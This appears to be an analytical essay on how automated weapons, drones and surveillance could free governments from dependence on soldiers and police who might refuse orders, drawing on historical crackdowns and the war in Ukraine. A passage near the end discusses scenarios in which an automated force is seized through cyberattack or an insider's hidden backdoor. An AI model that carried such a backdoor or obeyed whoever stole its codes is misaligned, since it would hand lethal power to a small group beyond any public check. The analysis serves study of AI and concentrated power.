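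As far as anyone knows, nobody in Leipzig gave a direct order to shoot that evening, so there was none to disobey. A local official had to choose between a massacre that might fail and a retreat that his superiors might punish, and he had good reason to doubt that some of his men would obey. The risk of refusal often deters officials from giving the order, and a dataset that counts only open mutinies misses these cases.

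China's leaders also failed at first to get the army into Beijing. They imposed martial law in the city on 20 May 1989, but residents surrounded the army's trucks on the outskirts, gave the soldiers food and water, and argued with them. The troops withdrew after a few days. General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his 38th Group Army, one of the best units near the capital, into the city.

The leaders then dealt with each kind of refusal. They removed Xu, who later went to prison, and gave his army to other officers. They brought in units from many parts of the country, perhaps 200,000 men, so that the operation did not depend on any one commander. Officers kept the soldiers away from newspapers and residents, and told them they were facing a counter-revolutionary riot. On the night of 3 June the army moved in again, this time with orders to reach Tiananmen Square by morning. Xu's former troops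 were among those who opened fire on the way. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand.

At least one division commander reportedly kept his men out of the killing by claiming that his radio was not picking up orders, but other units still reached the square.

The Chinese leadership had two weeks to find replacements, whereas Hackenberg had to decide within an hour or so. The leaders in Beijing were also willing to give the order, while those in East Berlin hesitated and had an ally that would not rescue them. The cases differ in too many ways to say which difference was decisive. But the Chinese leadership needed a huge number of soldiers to make individual refusals harmless, and doing so would have been much easier with a force that needed fewer people.

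### Getting round refusal since then

When crowds converged on Belgrade in October 2000 to make Slobodan Milošević accept his election defeat, police officers ignored an order to fire. Some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. According to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth believes autocrats have learned from such episodes. They train their forces to suppress sympathy for protesters, dismiss officers whose loyalty is in doubt, and sometimes bring in outsiders who will not recognize anyone.

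In 2011, Bahrain's Sunni monarchy faced protests mainly by the country's Shia majority, but it had largely kept Shia citizens out of its security forces and had recruited many Sunni foreigners. That March, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more than a thousand soldiers and police officers. They mostly guarded important sites, which freed Bahrain's own forces to clear the streets. Kingma Neu (2018) points out that Egypt's military defected during the same wave of uprisings and Bahrain's did not. The Egyptian army drew its conscripts from the whole country, so its generals had much less reason to trust them.

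These methods have drawbacks. Foreign troops make a ruler depend on the government that sent them, and purges remove competent officers along with disloyal ones. Some rulers divide their forces into rival units that can watch one another. Dworschak, in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, cites research showing that this can create grievances and make defection more likely, but argues that the effect depends largely on why the government divided them.

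In Nepal in 2025, obedient police could not keep the government in power without an army willing to fight for it. On 8 September, police in Kathmandu fired on young people protesting against corruption and a ban on social media. Nineteen people died that day, and the killings made the protests much larger. The next day crowds burned the parliament building, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. The army flew ministers to safety but did not fight to keep them in power. It took control of the streets that night, and its chief helped arrange talks that led to an interim government.

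Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began in late December 2025 and spread across the country. In January 2026 the authorities cut off the internet and killed protesters on a scale far beyond earlier crackdowns. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted many more. The security forces did not defect on a large scale. Iran has a conscript army, but its rulers rely mainly on two other forces to suppress protests: the Revolutionary Guards, created to protect the regime, and the Basij, a militia under the Guards' command. Having conscripts in the army gives people little protection if the government can use other forces against them.

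### From fewer people to none

For two centuries, advances in weapons have been reducing the number of people a government needs. Hariri and Wingender note that among countries with the same military spending, those with better weapons have smaller armies, and they compare this with labour productivity. If putting down a revolt takes a fixed amount of force, weapons that make each soldier ten times as effective cut the number of soldiers needed by nine-tenths.

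A smaller force is also easier to fill with loyal people. Suppose a country has 100,000 soldiers and only 5 percent of them would obey an order to fire on any crowd. Those 5,000 are too few for a ruler who needs 50,000 riflemen, but enough for one who needs 4,000 men with machine guns and armoured vehicles, provided he knows which men to choose. Better weapons can therefore help a ruler overcome refusal even if soldiers become no more obedient. Identifying the loyal men is difficult because soldiers who doubt the regime have good reason to hide it.

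But more powerful weapons alone don't reduce the number of soldiers needed to zero. In August 1991, hardliners trying to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev sent tanks into Moscow. Several crews went over to the Russian parliament, which was resisting the coup, and the KGB's best special unit declined to storm the building. The coup collapsed within three days, even though the plotters had weapons far more powerful than muskets and men they had picked for their loyalty.

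The two centuries of data on weapons suggest that drones and ground robots that still need operators should continue the old trend, making it easier for a government to survive with a small number of carefully chosen people. The data cannot show what would happen if that number fell to zero, because every government in them that put down an uprising relied on people who could have refused.

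## How far machines have replaced soldiers and police so far

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the largest test yet of whether machines can replace soldiers. Drones now cause most of the deaths there, but both armies still struggle to find enough soldiers. Police forces elsewhere have bought machines mainly to find and watch people, and still rely on officers to arrest them.

### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

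Ukraine's General Staff attributes about 70 percent of Russian casualties to drones. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, reports the General Staff's figures for September 2026, when 46,230 Russian soldiers were killed or too badly wounded to return, 32,739 of them by drones. The researchers Matlack and Gill put the share as high as 80 percent. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July, credits drones with 95 percent of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, but a strike on a vehicle or an empty trench may cause no casualties.

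These counts come from Ukraine, whose units have a reason to inflate them. Units earn points for each kill they can prove on video and exchange the points for more drones and other equipment. Russia has been recruiting about 30,000 men a month, so if it really lost 46,000 in September, its army shrank by about 16,000 that month. Even if the total is too high, the way both armies fight shows how much drones matter. Rushton reports that drones can easily find and kill people in a zone that reaches 20 kilometres, and that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Russia used 8,836 exploding drones in 24 hours in early December and more than 10,000 on one day in October, according to Katola (2026), in *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*.

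Drones still depend on the weather. On 13 November, when Russian troops attacked under fog, Ukraine's drone forces hit 437 of them, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*).

The work ground robots have taken over from soldiers is mostly transport. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) cites the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's count of robot missions to deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded, which rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August. Each of these trips might otherwise have exposed several soldiers to drones.

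The robots don't last long, though, so an army can replace its porters with them only if its factories can replace the robots it loses. Near the city of Kupiansk, robots used to survive 12 to 15 missions and now survive three or four, a commander says in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026). If they lasted only that long everywhere, August's missions would have used up about 7,000 robots, compared with fewer than 2,000 at the old rate.

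Assaults have proved harder to automate. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Ukraine attacked Russian lines in autumn 2026 with 28 armed ground robots and no soldiers, and that Russian drones defeated them. Axe expects later attempts to do better because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

Robots also change what a government owes to those who do its fighting. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* quotes someone who says of the robots, "Basically, we don't need to feel for them." That is a good reason to send robots to the front, but it also means the government has no sacrifice to repay.

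### Replacing a soldier or moving him back

A drone pilot in a cellar several kilometres behind the front is still a soldier. The army has to recruit and train him, and he can desert or refuse an order. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) therefore focus on the crews who operate Ukraine's "uncrewed" aircraft.

Ukraine's drone crews are large. About 80,000 Ukrainians take part in drone operations in some way, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*, and the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones, advertise about two non-flying jobs for every pilot's job. Militarnyi's *“10 Russians per month” Proposed as New Standard* reports that, according to the branch's commander, Robert Brovdi, the average Ukrainian strike crew hits 3.14 Russian soldiers a month and all crews together hit 31,500. Those figures imply about 10,000 strike crews, so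 Ukraine has roughly eight people in drone operations per strike crew. Some of these people fly reconnaissance or shoot down Russian drones, so eight is a rough upper estimate of how many a strike crew needs.

One Ukrainian operator typically flies one drone, whereas most other armies need several people per drone and older large drones can need 150 to 200, according to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, estimates that Russia's drone units also grew, from 86,000 people to 114,000 between January and May 2026 (*Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*, The Kyiv Independent).

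Drone operators stationed farther back are safer than infantry but still in danger. RUSI's Justin Bronk told BFBS Forces News that more Ukrainian operators had died over one summer because Russia had begun to target their hiding places. A study from the Australian Army Research Centre describes drones as killing remotely "at no risk to the operator", which is wrong in Ukraine. A government that relies on drone operators still asks people to risk their lives for it, but it needs fewer of them, and their skills take longer to replace.

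In some sectors at most 12 Ukrainian fighters hold between 5 and 10 kilometres of front, with drones, mines and sensors covering the gaps, according to Livingstone (2026) in *‘We don’t have infantry’*. This equipment is replacing soldiers, but a shortage of troops forced Ukraine to rely on it. Many front-line units have only 50 to 60 percent of the people they are supposed to have, and some have 30 percent. An army with enough soldiers might well use more of them to hold the same ground, so 12 is a poor guide to how few an army needs.

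Better software could reduce the number of pilots. Many drones can already follow a target by themselves for the last few hundred metres, so jamming doesn't save the target, although a person has usually chosen it. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes a Ukrainian unit in which one operator controls a whole raid, and says that developers are adding autonomy because the army is short of people. But the total number of people needed falls by a smaller share than the number of pilots. If each of five bombers needs a pilot and two others to arm, launch and repair it, the unit needs 15 people. If one pilot flies all five, it needs 11, a cut of 27 percent in people compared with 80 percent in pilots.

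Armies that use machines still need people to build them. Matlack and Gill expect Ukraine to make seven million drones in 2026, after making almost none in 2022. Ukrainian officials put the workforce of the whole arms industry at about 300,000 in 2024. Workers the army cannot do without could in principle bargain as soldiers once did, but that depends on who they are. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Russia had staffed a large drone factory in Tatarstan partly with vocational students and young women from Africa, some of whom had expected different work. These workers are in a poor position to demand anything from the Russian state.

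### Both armies still want recruits

Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the Ukrainian president's office, said in August 2026 that Ukraine must mobilize at least 30,000 people a month (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine must mobilize at least 30,000 people per month, Budanov says*). The army has too few soldiers to exploit the advantages its drones have won, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026). In March Fedorov said that about 2 million men were evading service and that 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission.

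These men have leverage, and the government has responded with better terms. The Irish Times' *Ukraine’s army reforms aim to tackle chronic manpower shortage and exhaustion* (2026) describes new contracts with more money, a fixed term and a guaranteed six months away from duty afterwards. *Promised discharge, but no trust* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that only about 8,600 people signed one in the first four months, because troops doubt that the army will let them go. This is a commitment problem, because a government that is desperate for soldiers today will probably be just as desperate when the contract ends.

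Russia's army in Ukraine grew as drones spread. *The composition of Russian forces in Ukraine* (Kluge, 2026) estimates the army's size by dividing Russian budget spending on monthly bonuses for men at the front by the amount each man gets.

| Year | Mobilized men | Contract soldiers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 293,000 | 230,407 | 523,548 |
| 2024 | 246,303 | 420,811 | 667,114 |
| 2025 | 168,594 | 554,883 | 723,477 |

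Some men receive the bonus while recovering from an injury, so the number in the field is probably a little lower, but the trend is still clear.

Russia recruited fewer soldiers in 2026, but probably not because it wanted fewer. *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high* (Kluge, 2026) estimates from regional budgets that 327,000 new contracts had been signed that year by early December, 12 percent fewer than at the same point in 2025. The average regional signing bonus had risen by 31 percent to 1.68 million rubles. If machines had reduced the demand for men, bonuses should have fallen along with recruitment. Their rise suggests that willing men are getting scarcer. Some regions did cut their bonuses late in the year, perhaps because they had met their targets or run short of money.

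The Kremlin could compel men to serve, as it did in 2022, but it prefers to pay them. Eckel, in *Russia Still Needs More Soldiers*, describes it as desperate to avoid another mobilization, though officials also use coercive recruiting tactics. Ordinary Russians therefore still have some leverage over an autocratic government that uses thousands of drones a day, which gets them money but no political rights. That fits Ticchi and Vindigni's model, since a government that pays a large bonus on signing has few promises left to break.

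Machines can spread without reducing the need for soldiers, because the enemy has machines too. Drones kill soldiers, who must then be replaced, and a general willing to lose men can keep attacking. Russia suffered its highest monthly losses of the war in October 2026, partly because junior commanders had no authority to call off failing attacks, according to Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026). Without drones, Ukraine would very probably need an even larger army. But a government that cannot find enough soldiers still has to bargain with them, however many machines it owns.

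Both governments in the war adopted whatever worked soonest, and neither has tried to fight without people. The war does not show what would happen if machines could also hold ground, repair one another and choose their own targets.

### American and Chinese programmes

The United States is buying a large number of drones by its own standards, but far fewer than Ukraine. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, but according to press reports only hundreds had been delivered by the deadline. In December 2025 the Pentagon set out a plan to buy about 300,000 small attack drones in stages for about $1 billion, with the price falling from $5,000 to $2,300 each. A month earlier, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll had said the Army wanted at least a million drones within two or three years.

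These purchases have not come with cuts in troops. Congress authorized an active-duty Army of 442,300 soldiers for 2025 and 454,000 for 2026.

China publishes no comparable totals for its drones. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025 it displayed uncrewed aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. In January 2026 state television reported a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. If this worked in battle, it would reduce the number of people needed per aircraft far more than having one pilot control five bombers, but a test has no enemy jamming the radio or hunting the launch crew. China's 2019 defence white paper puts its armed forces at 2 million, after a cut of 300,000 that Xi Jinping announced in 2015, well before small drones transformed the war in Ukraine.

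### Police still make the arrests

Police mostly use machines to work out where officers should go. London's Metropolitan Police parks vans with cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025 the cameras scanned about 3 million faces, and officers made 962 arrests as a result, according to the force's annual report. In January 2026 the government said it would increase the number of such vans in England and Wales from 10 to 50. England and Wales had about 146,000 police officers in March 2025, slightly more than in 2010, so the cameras have not yet replaced many of them.

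Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018, and by the department's own count, a drone removes the need for a patrol car in about a quarter of cases. Predictive systems use past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, but officers still do the work on the street. In 2020, Los Angeles stopped using its best-known system for forecasting where crimes would happen.

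Police have used machines to apply force, but rarely and with a person in control. In 2016 officers in Dallas killed a gunman by detonating explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. In 2018 Israeli forces used drones to drop tear gas on Palestinian crowds at the Gaza border. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police kill with remote-controlled robots in extreme cases, and reversed the decision a week later after a public outcry.

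Machines have a bigger effect on repression when they select people for officers to detain. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems from countries including the United States, Britain, Russia and China. It finds features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, including the use of administrative records for law enforcement and operators who do not comply with rules on human oversight. Its framework includes "anticipatory repression", which covers coercion, intimidation and harassment before anyone has acted.

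Two of the six systems show how this works. Moscow's Sfera network recognizes faces in the metro, and police have used it to detain people on their way to protests. In China's Xinjiang region, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras and phones to flag people as suspicious. According to a leaked official bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training.

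Police still had to find and detain those people. The scholars Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang had advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in about a year from the summer of 2016, far more than in earlier years. A system that identifies thousands of new suspects a week creates work for police who might otherwise not have known whom to detain. So in policing, as in war, a government can install machines and hire people at the same time.

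### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best statistical evidence on whether such technology prevents unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They collected nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified those for facial-recognition AI from specialist firms. They measured unrest using 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database compiled automatically from news reports.

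They first found that local governments bought more facial recognition for their police, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the quarter after unrest nearby. This makes the second question, whether the technology works, harder to answer. If places with more unrest buy more cameras, a simple comparison may show more unrest where there are more cameras, even if the cameras help prevent it.

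Beraja and his coauthors got round this with the weather, which no local government controls. People protest more when conditions are good for going out. In outline, the researchers estimated

unrest = *a* × *W* + *b* × *W* × *A* + other factors,

where *W* measures how favourable the weather is for protest and *A* is how much facial recognition the local police had already bought. A positive *a* means that good weather brings people out. A negative *b* means that it brings out fewer of them where the police have more of the technology, and this is what the study found.

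Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition are not decided by chance. A local government that buys it probably does other things to discourage protest, such as hiring informers, and *b* may partly reflect those. The researchers adjusted for differences such as local wealth, but they could not account for every other measure an official worried about unrest might take. GDELT also counts only events that reach the news, and officials who invest in surveillance may be better at keeping protests out of it. The result is good evidence that places with more facial recognition had less visible unrest, but weaker evidence that the cameras alone were responsible.

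The study ends before November 2022, when people protested against China's Covid restrictions in some of the world's most heavily watched cities, including Shanghai and Beijing. Surveillance did not stop people from gathering. In the following days, police used phone data and cameras to find participants and called or visited them at home. The protests did not resume on the same scale, although the government also dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

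This kind of surveillance can make officers less likely to refuse orders without replacing any of them. In Leipzig in 1989, Hackenberg held back partly because he doubted his men would fire on 70,000 people. If police had been able to identify the regular marchers a month earlier and visit them one at a time, he might never have faced that choice. Each visit would still have needed an officer, but an order to knock on a door is much easier to obey than an order to shoot into a crowd. Commanders would not have given an order their men were likely to refuse, so there would have been no refusal to record.

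Surveillance works less well when anger spreads too fast for police to single people out, or when people feel they have little left to lose. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that Iran had used drones and facial recognition to enforce its dress code for women. This did not prevent the protests that began that December, and the government then relied on armed men to respond.

### Rules on human control of weapons

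American policy does not require a person to approve each shot. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

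One officer who launches a hundred autonomous drones at an area could satisfy this standard. The officer would be responsible for what the drones did, which matters for the laws of war, but would also be the only person able to refuse, whereas each of a hundred riflemen could refuse. Rules that keep someone accountable don't necessarily keep enough people in the chain of command to make refusal likely.

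Even a person who approves every target may have little influence. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers using Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike. The Israeli military denied that it let a machine identify militants and said analysts had to check each target independently.

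Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on inhumane weapons. A group of experts had until 2026 to settle elements of a possible agreement. It held its final sessions in March and from late August, and was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November. Its drafts call for human judgment and control suited to the context, which would allow arrangements like the American one. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a stricter text. In December 2024, Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that 166 countries supported.

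The Geneva talks concern weapons in armed conflict, and the American directive binds only the military. Neither would stop a government from giving its police a machine that can use force on a crowd without a human decision. Limits on such machines would have to come from human rights law and from each country's legislature and courts.

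## Arguments about governments that need no human soldiers or police

No government can yet fight a war or put down an uprising without people, so forecasters rely on theories of why democracy spread to predict what a government with that ability would do. Most forecasters expect ordinary people to lose power. They disagree about whether automated force would be the main cause, and about who would end up controlling it.

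### Cheaper repression and costlier democracy

The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* (2016), by the political scientists Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk, applies Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to automation. In outline, the argument is:

1. Elites accept democracy when it costs them less than repressing the people who want it.
2. Automation will widen the gap between the owners of machines and everyone else. More voters will then want redistribution, and elites will have more to lose from it.
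3. Drones and surveillance will make repression cheaper, and elites will no longer have to worry about the loyalty of a large army.
4. Unrest will do elites less harm, because robots will keep working through a general strike.
5. Elites will therefore take over the democratic process or abolish it.

Only the third premise is about automated force. The second and fourth require machines to do most people's jobs, which is a much bigger change.

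Drutman and Mounk concede that elites will always need some human guards, if only to watch the screens, but argue that there will be few such jobs and many people who want them, so elites can pay enough to make defection unlikely. But high pay does not guarantee loyalty. Roman emperors paid the Praetorian Guard far more than ordinary soldiers, and in AD 193 the guardsmen murdered one emperor and sold the throne to the highest bidder. In Hariri and Wingender's data, better weapons did not protect rulers from coups either. A few guards who are hard to replace may have a lot of leverage, but this helps the public only if the guards take its side.

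In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) notes that states have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only the last two hundred. Garfinkel draws on Acemoglu and Robinson to explain the change. Factories are harder to confiscate and divide up than land, so industrial elites had less to fear from poor voters. They also needed educated workers, and crowded cities and mass armies made commoners more dangerous to them. If machines do all the work and suppress all the protests, most of these conditions would reverse. Garfinkel would bet on a major decline in democracy over the next several centuries, but warns that nobody can be confident about it.

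Nearly all of the five-thousand-year record comes from farming societies in which few people could read, so it is a poor guide to a rich, educated country where machines do the work. Garfinkel's case therefore depends mainly on the theory, and on machines replacing workers as well as soldiers.

The most systematic of these forecasts, von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted, then considers what AI would do to each cause. It ranks the automation of labour and rising inequality as the greatest threats, with automated armies and cheaper repression as contributing factors.

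That ranking is a judgement based on other people's studies. The review concentrates on transitions that rulers led or helped along and leaves out revolutions, where armed crowds and disobedient soldiers matter most, so it probably understates the importance of automated force. Still, the ranking fits the historical statistics, in which military service explains only a minority of franchise extensions.

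### Loyal machines and stolen machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways in which human security forces limit what a government can do to its people. A government cannot do too much harm to its soldiers and police, or to the communities they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organizations. Automation would weaken both checks, even if nobody intended it to. A government might automate because rival states were doing so, or because machines do not take bribes or build their own following.

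MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, worry more about deliberate seizures of power. Even a dictator relies on supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and they can abandon him. If he had an automated army and police that followed his every command, he would no longer need human soldiers and police. Human supporters also waver over the years, whereas he could keep replacing his machines' software with copies of a version he knew to be loyal.

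In another of their scenarios, someone seizes the automated force. A foreign enemy might take it over by cyberattack, or an insider at the company that built it might leave a hidden way in. An elected leader might use it to stay in office. Perfect obedience makes seizing the force more attractive, because machines that obey whoever holds the right codes will also obey someone who stole the codes. A plotter who once had to win over hundreds of officers might need to compromise only one system. Dictators would have reason to fear this too, but citizens would gain nothing if one small group took the machines from another.

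Occupying a hostile country takes many soldiers, and as the political scientist Erik Gartzke writes in *Blood and robots* (2019), "heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control". A common rule of thumb among military planners is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or a million for a country of 50 million. Gartzke thinks this burden helped to end European colonialism, and that cheap ground robots could make occupation attractive again. A government that could use machines to hold down a foreign population could also use them at home. Gartzke calls this domestic use "highly speculative", and the war in Ukraine so far supports his caution, since ground robots there mostly carry supplies.

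Gartzke also expects weaker enemies to attack civilians when there are no soldiers to kill on the battlefield. Citizens would then share the dangers of war without fighting in it. That might revive the compensatory argument for taxing the rich, since ordinary people would again be making a sacrifice. But it would not increase their bargaining power, because they would be in danger whether or not they agreed to it.

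Some also worry that voters will no longer restrain their government's foreign wars. Bradley Craycraft, a US Army major, argues in *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that mass armies forced governments to win the public's consent for war and that autonomous weapons will remove that need. The effect may be smaller than Craycraft fears, since Margulies found that countries with conscription were no less likely to start armed disputes than those without it.

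### Ruling people who do not consent

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 blog post, suggests that a state's military strength may soon stop depending on its popularity, and that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at. The best objection in the discussion below the post came from a reader who argued that the hard part of an occupation is getting people to accept the government's authority, and that robots are no better at this than riflemen. Robots can guard a mine, but people who hate the government can wreck the road, power line and port that the mine depends on. The reader said no practical number of robots could stop them unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel the whole population.

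The American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan support this objection. The United States defeated both governments within weeks, using some of the best weapons in the world, and then spent years failing to suppress insurgents who had rifles and homemade bombs.

Another reader replied that a ruler might want only the raw materials. If robots could dig them up and turn them into more robots, he would not need the inhabitants' consent or labour. A third pointed out that the two sides largely agreed about how this would work and differed over whether a ruler would be willing to kill. Plenty of past rulers have been, but they needed many people to do the killing. Automated weapons would remove that limit, so the exception that the objection mentions might become less rare.

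One reply to the objection works only for foreign wars, where a government can achieve its aims by destroying an enemy's missiles and factories without sending in troops. At home, the government has to live with the population indefinitely.

Rulers also have many options between winning consent and killing everyone. Most autocracies rely on fear, selective arrests and enough prosperity to keep most people quiet. Machines could help rulers frighten and arrest people without making a revolt hopeless. The reader who raised the objection guessed that governments lose this kind of struggle between 5 and 20 percent of the time. Suppose a ruler values his position at 100 and would lose 8 by making concessions that prevent a revolt. If the revolt has a 10 percent chance of success, his expected loss from refusing is 10, so he makes the concessions. If machines reduce that chance to 5 percent, his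 expected loss is only 5, so he refuses. The threat of revolt can therefore stop winning concessions long before a government can pacify the country.

### Work that a government cannot force

Rulers need people to produce things as well as to leave the mines and power lines alone. In a set of slides called *Democracy and Robots*, Gartzke models the state as an organization that collects income, shares it with the supporters it needs and represses everyone else. The state will not repress people if repression costs more than it brings in, or if their income is hard to seize. Military automation makes repression cheaper, but Gartzke makes an exception for knowledge work. A guard can see whether a miner is digging but not whether an engineer is thinking, so a government has to offer the engineer rewards.

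Suppose an economy produces 100 when people work willingly, and a ruler who governs by consent can spend 30 of that as he likes. If he rules by force, he can take 70 percent of output, but people produce less and he has to pay for enforcement, which costs 20 with human forces and 5 with machines.

| Who does most of the work | Output under force | Ruler's gain with human enforcers | Ruler's gain with machine enforcers |
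|---|---|---|---|
| Miners and farm labourers | 60 | 22 | 37 |
| Engineers and other knowledge workers | 30 | 1 | 16 |
| Machines | 100 | 50 | 65 |

Automated enforcement changes the ruler's choice only in the first row, where it makes force more profitable than consent. He still gains more from an economy of engineers if they cooperate. Once machines do the work, force is more profitable even with human enforcers. This is a good reason to rank automated labour above automated policing, as von Knebel does. But human enforcers might still refuse to obey, so citizens would be in the weakest position if machines did both the work and the enforcement.

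A government's need for workers limits how badly it can treat them but does much less to protect democracy, because people may cooperate without having a vote. China has millions of engineers and no free national elections, so decent pay and a tolerable life seem to be enough for many of them. Even an elite that needed nobody's work might provide good public services to keep people content, as the Gulf monarchies do. Von Knebel suggests that such autocracies could be the most stable of all.

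Taxes give citizens some leverage as well. Von Knebel thinks that the need to tax people to pay for wars might still restrain governments even if they no longer needed soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that states depend on most people paying taxes voluntarily, because they could not afford to force everyone. But this leverage depends on people having taxable income. If most income went to companies that owned machines, the government would need those companies' cooperation much more than the public's.

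### Drones that anyone can build

A government's opponents might also get autonomous weapons. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-state groups within two decades. Governments would then have a reason to keep the public content, as they did when rebels could get rifles. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that building and using a swarm of drones is currently much cheaper than defending against one. They estimate that a single large aircraft hangar could hold enough insect-sized drones to kill everyone on Earth.

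Armed citizens have had little success in preserving democracy so far. Von Knebel reports little correlation between countries' rates of gun ownership and democratic government. Libyans owned about 15 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but they still needed help from NATO's aircraft to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Defenders of armed citizenship reply that the public doesn't have to be able to win, since a ruler may hold back if putting down a revolt would bring heavy losses. Drones would strengthen this reply if they let rebels destroy tanks, radar stations and ministers' homes.

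However, the war in Ukraine is weak evidence of what rebels could do with drones. Ukraine's drone forces have the support of a state, a large arms industry and foreign allies. Rebels would have to get motors, batteries and explosives past a government that could watch imports and trace purchases. Even if they could hit targets, they might still be unable to hold a city or collect taxes. A ruler afraid of assassination might also increase surveillance.

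An even larger difficulty is that drones do not give everyone equal power. A march of 70,000 people shows a government how many oppose it, and that number is hard to fake. Twenty people with explosive drones might do more damage than the march even if nobody agreed with them, and they could attack an elected government as easily as a dictator. Cheap drones may therefore keep rulers afraid without giving the majority more influence.

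Another reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* thought the outcome would depend on whether a young engineer with a cheap drone or the head of a company with a frontier AI model mattered more in war. If armies needed large numbers of skilled drone operators, those operators could bargain with the government, though they would be a much smaller group than the conscripts of 1916.

### Democracies that already exist

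Most of these forecasts are based on theories of why elites first shared power, but citizens of existing democracies already have the votes, courts and parties that helped voting rights survive the end of conscription. They can vote out a government that buys a robot police force. They would also have time, because automating a country's forces would take years and many budgets, and the government would still depend on human soldiers, police and workers during those years.

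This objection is strong against a slow withdrawal of rights but weaker against a sudden one. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within about two and a half hours, 190 legislators got into the chamber and voted to end it. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. One commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out and that he had not done it. Forethought, a research organization that studies AI and concentrated power, says in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that refusals like this probably prevented something much worse.

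South Korea's constitution gave the legislators the right to end martial law, but they could use it only because they could reach the chamber. If machines had sealed every entrance within minutes, the legislators would still have had that right but could not have met to vote. Courts and elections may weaken over years, and their survival may then depend on whether armed forces obey an unlawful order within a few hours.

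### What citizens could still withhold

The table separates the effects of automating armies and police alone from those that would follow only if machines also took over most jobs.

| Source of leverage | Effect of automated force alone | Further effect if machines also did most work |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | The government needs few recruits, so most people have no service to trade for rights | Workers who make weapons and supplies lose their leverage too |
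| Refusing orders | Only the people who command, program and maintain the machines can still refuse | Those people become fewer, and officials who could obstruct the government disappear |
| Revolt | Police can detect and suppress it more easily, but sabotage remains possible | Disorder does less damage to production, so the government can wait longer |
| Work | Strikes still hurt, because machines that break up a picket line cannot do the strikers' jobs | Strikes lose most of their effect |
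| Taxes | The government still needs the public's taxes | The government lives mainly on taxes from the owners of machines |
| Votes | The right remains, but voters have less protection against a leader who ignores the result | More voters may depend on payments from the government they are supposed to control |
| Legitimacy | The government needs fewer willing enforcers, but still needs people to obey most laws unprompted | The government needs much less from the public beyond an absence of sabotage |

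Automating force would, by itself, mainly weaken the leverage people have from fighting, refusing orders and revolting. Where conscription has already ended, the biggest losses would be in refusal and revolt. People would still have leverage through their work and taxes, and strikers have won the vote before without armed threats. But a general strike takes days or weeks to hurt a government, so it is a poor defence against a seizure of power that takes one night.

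### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

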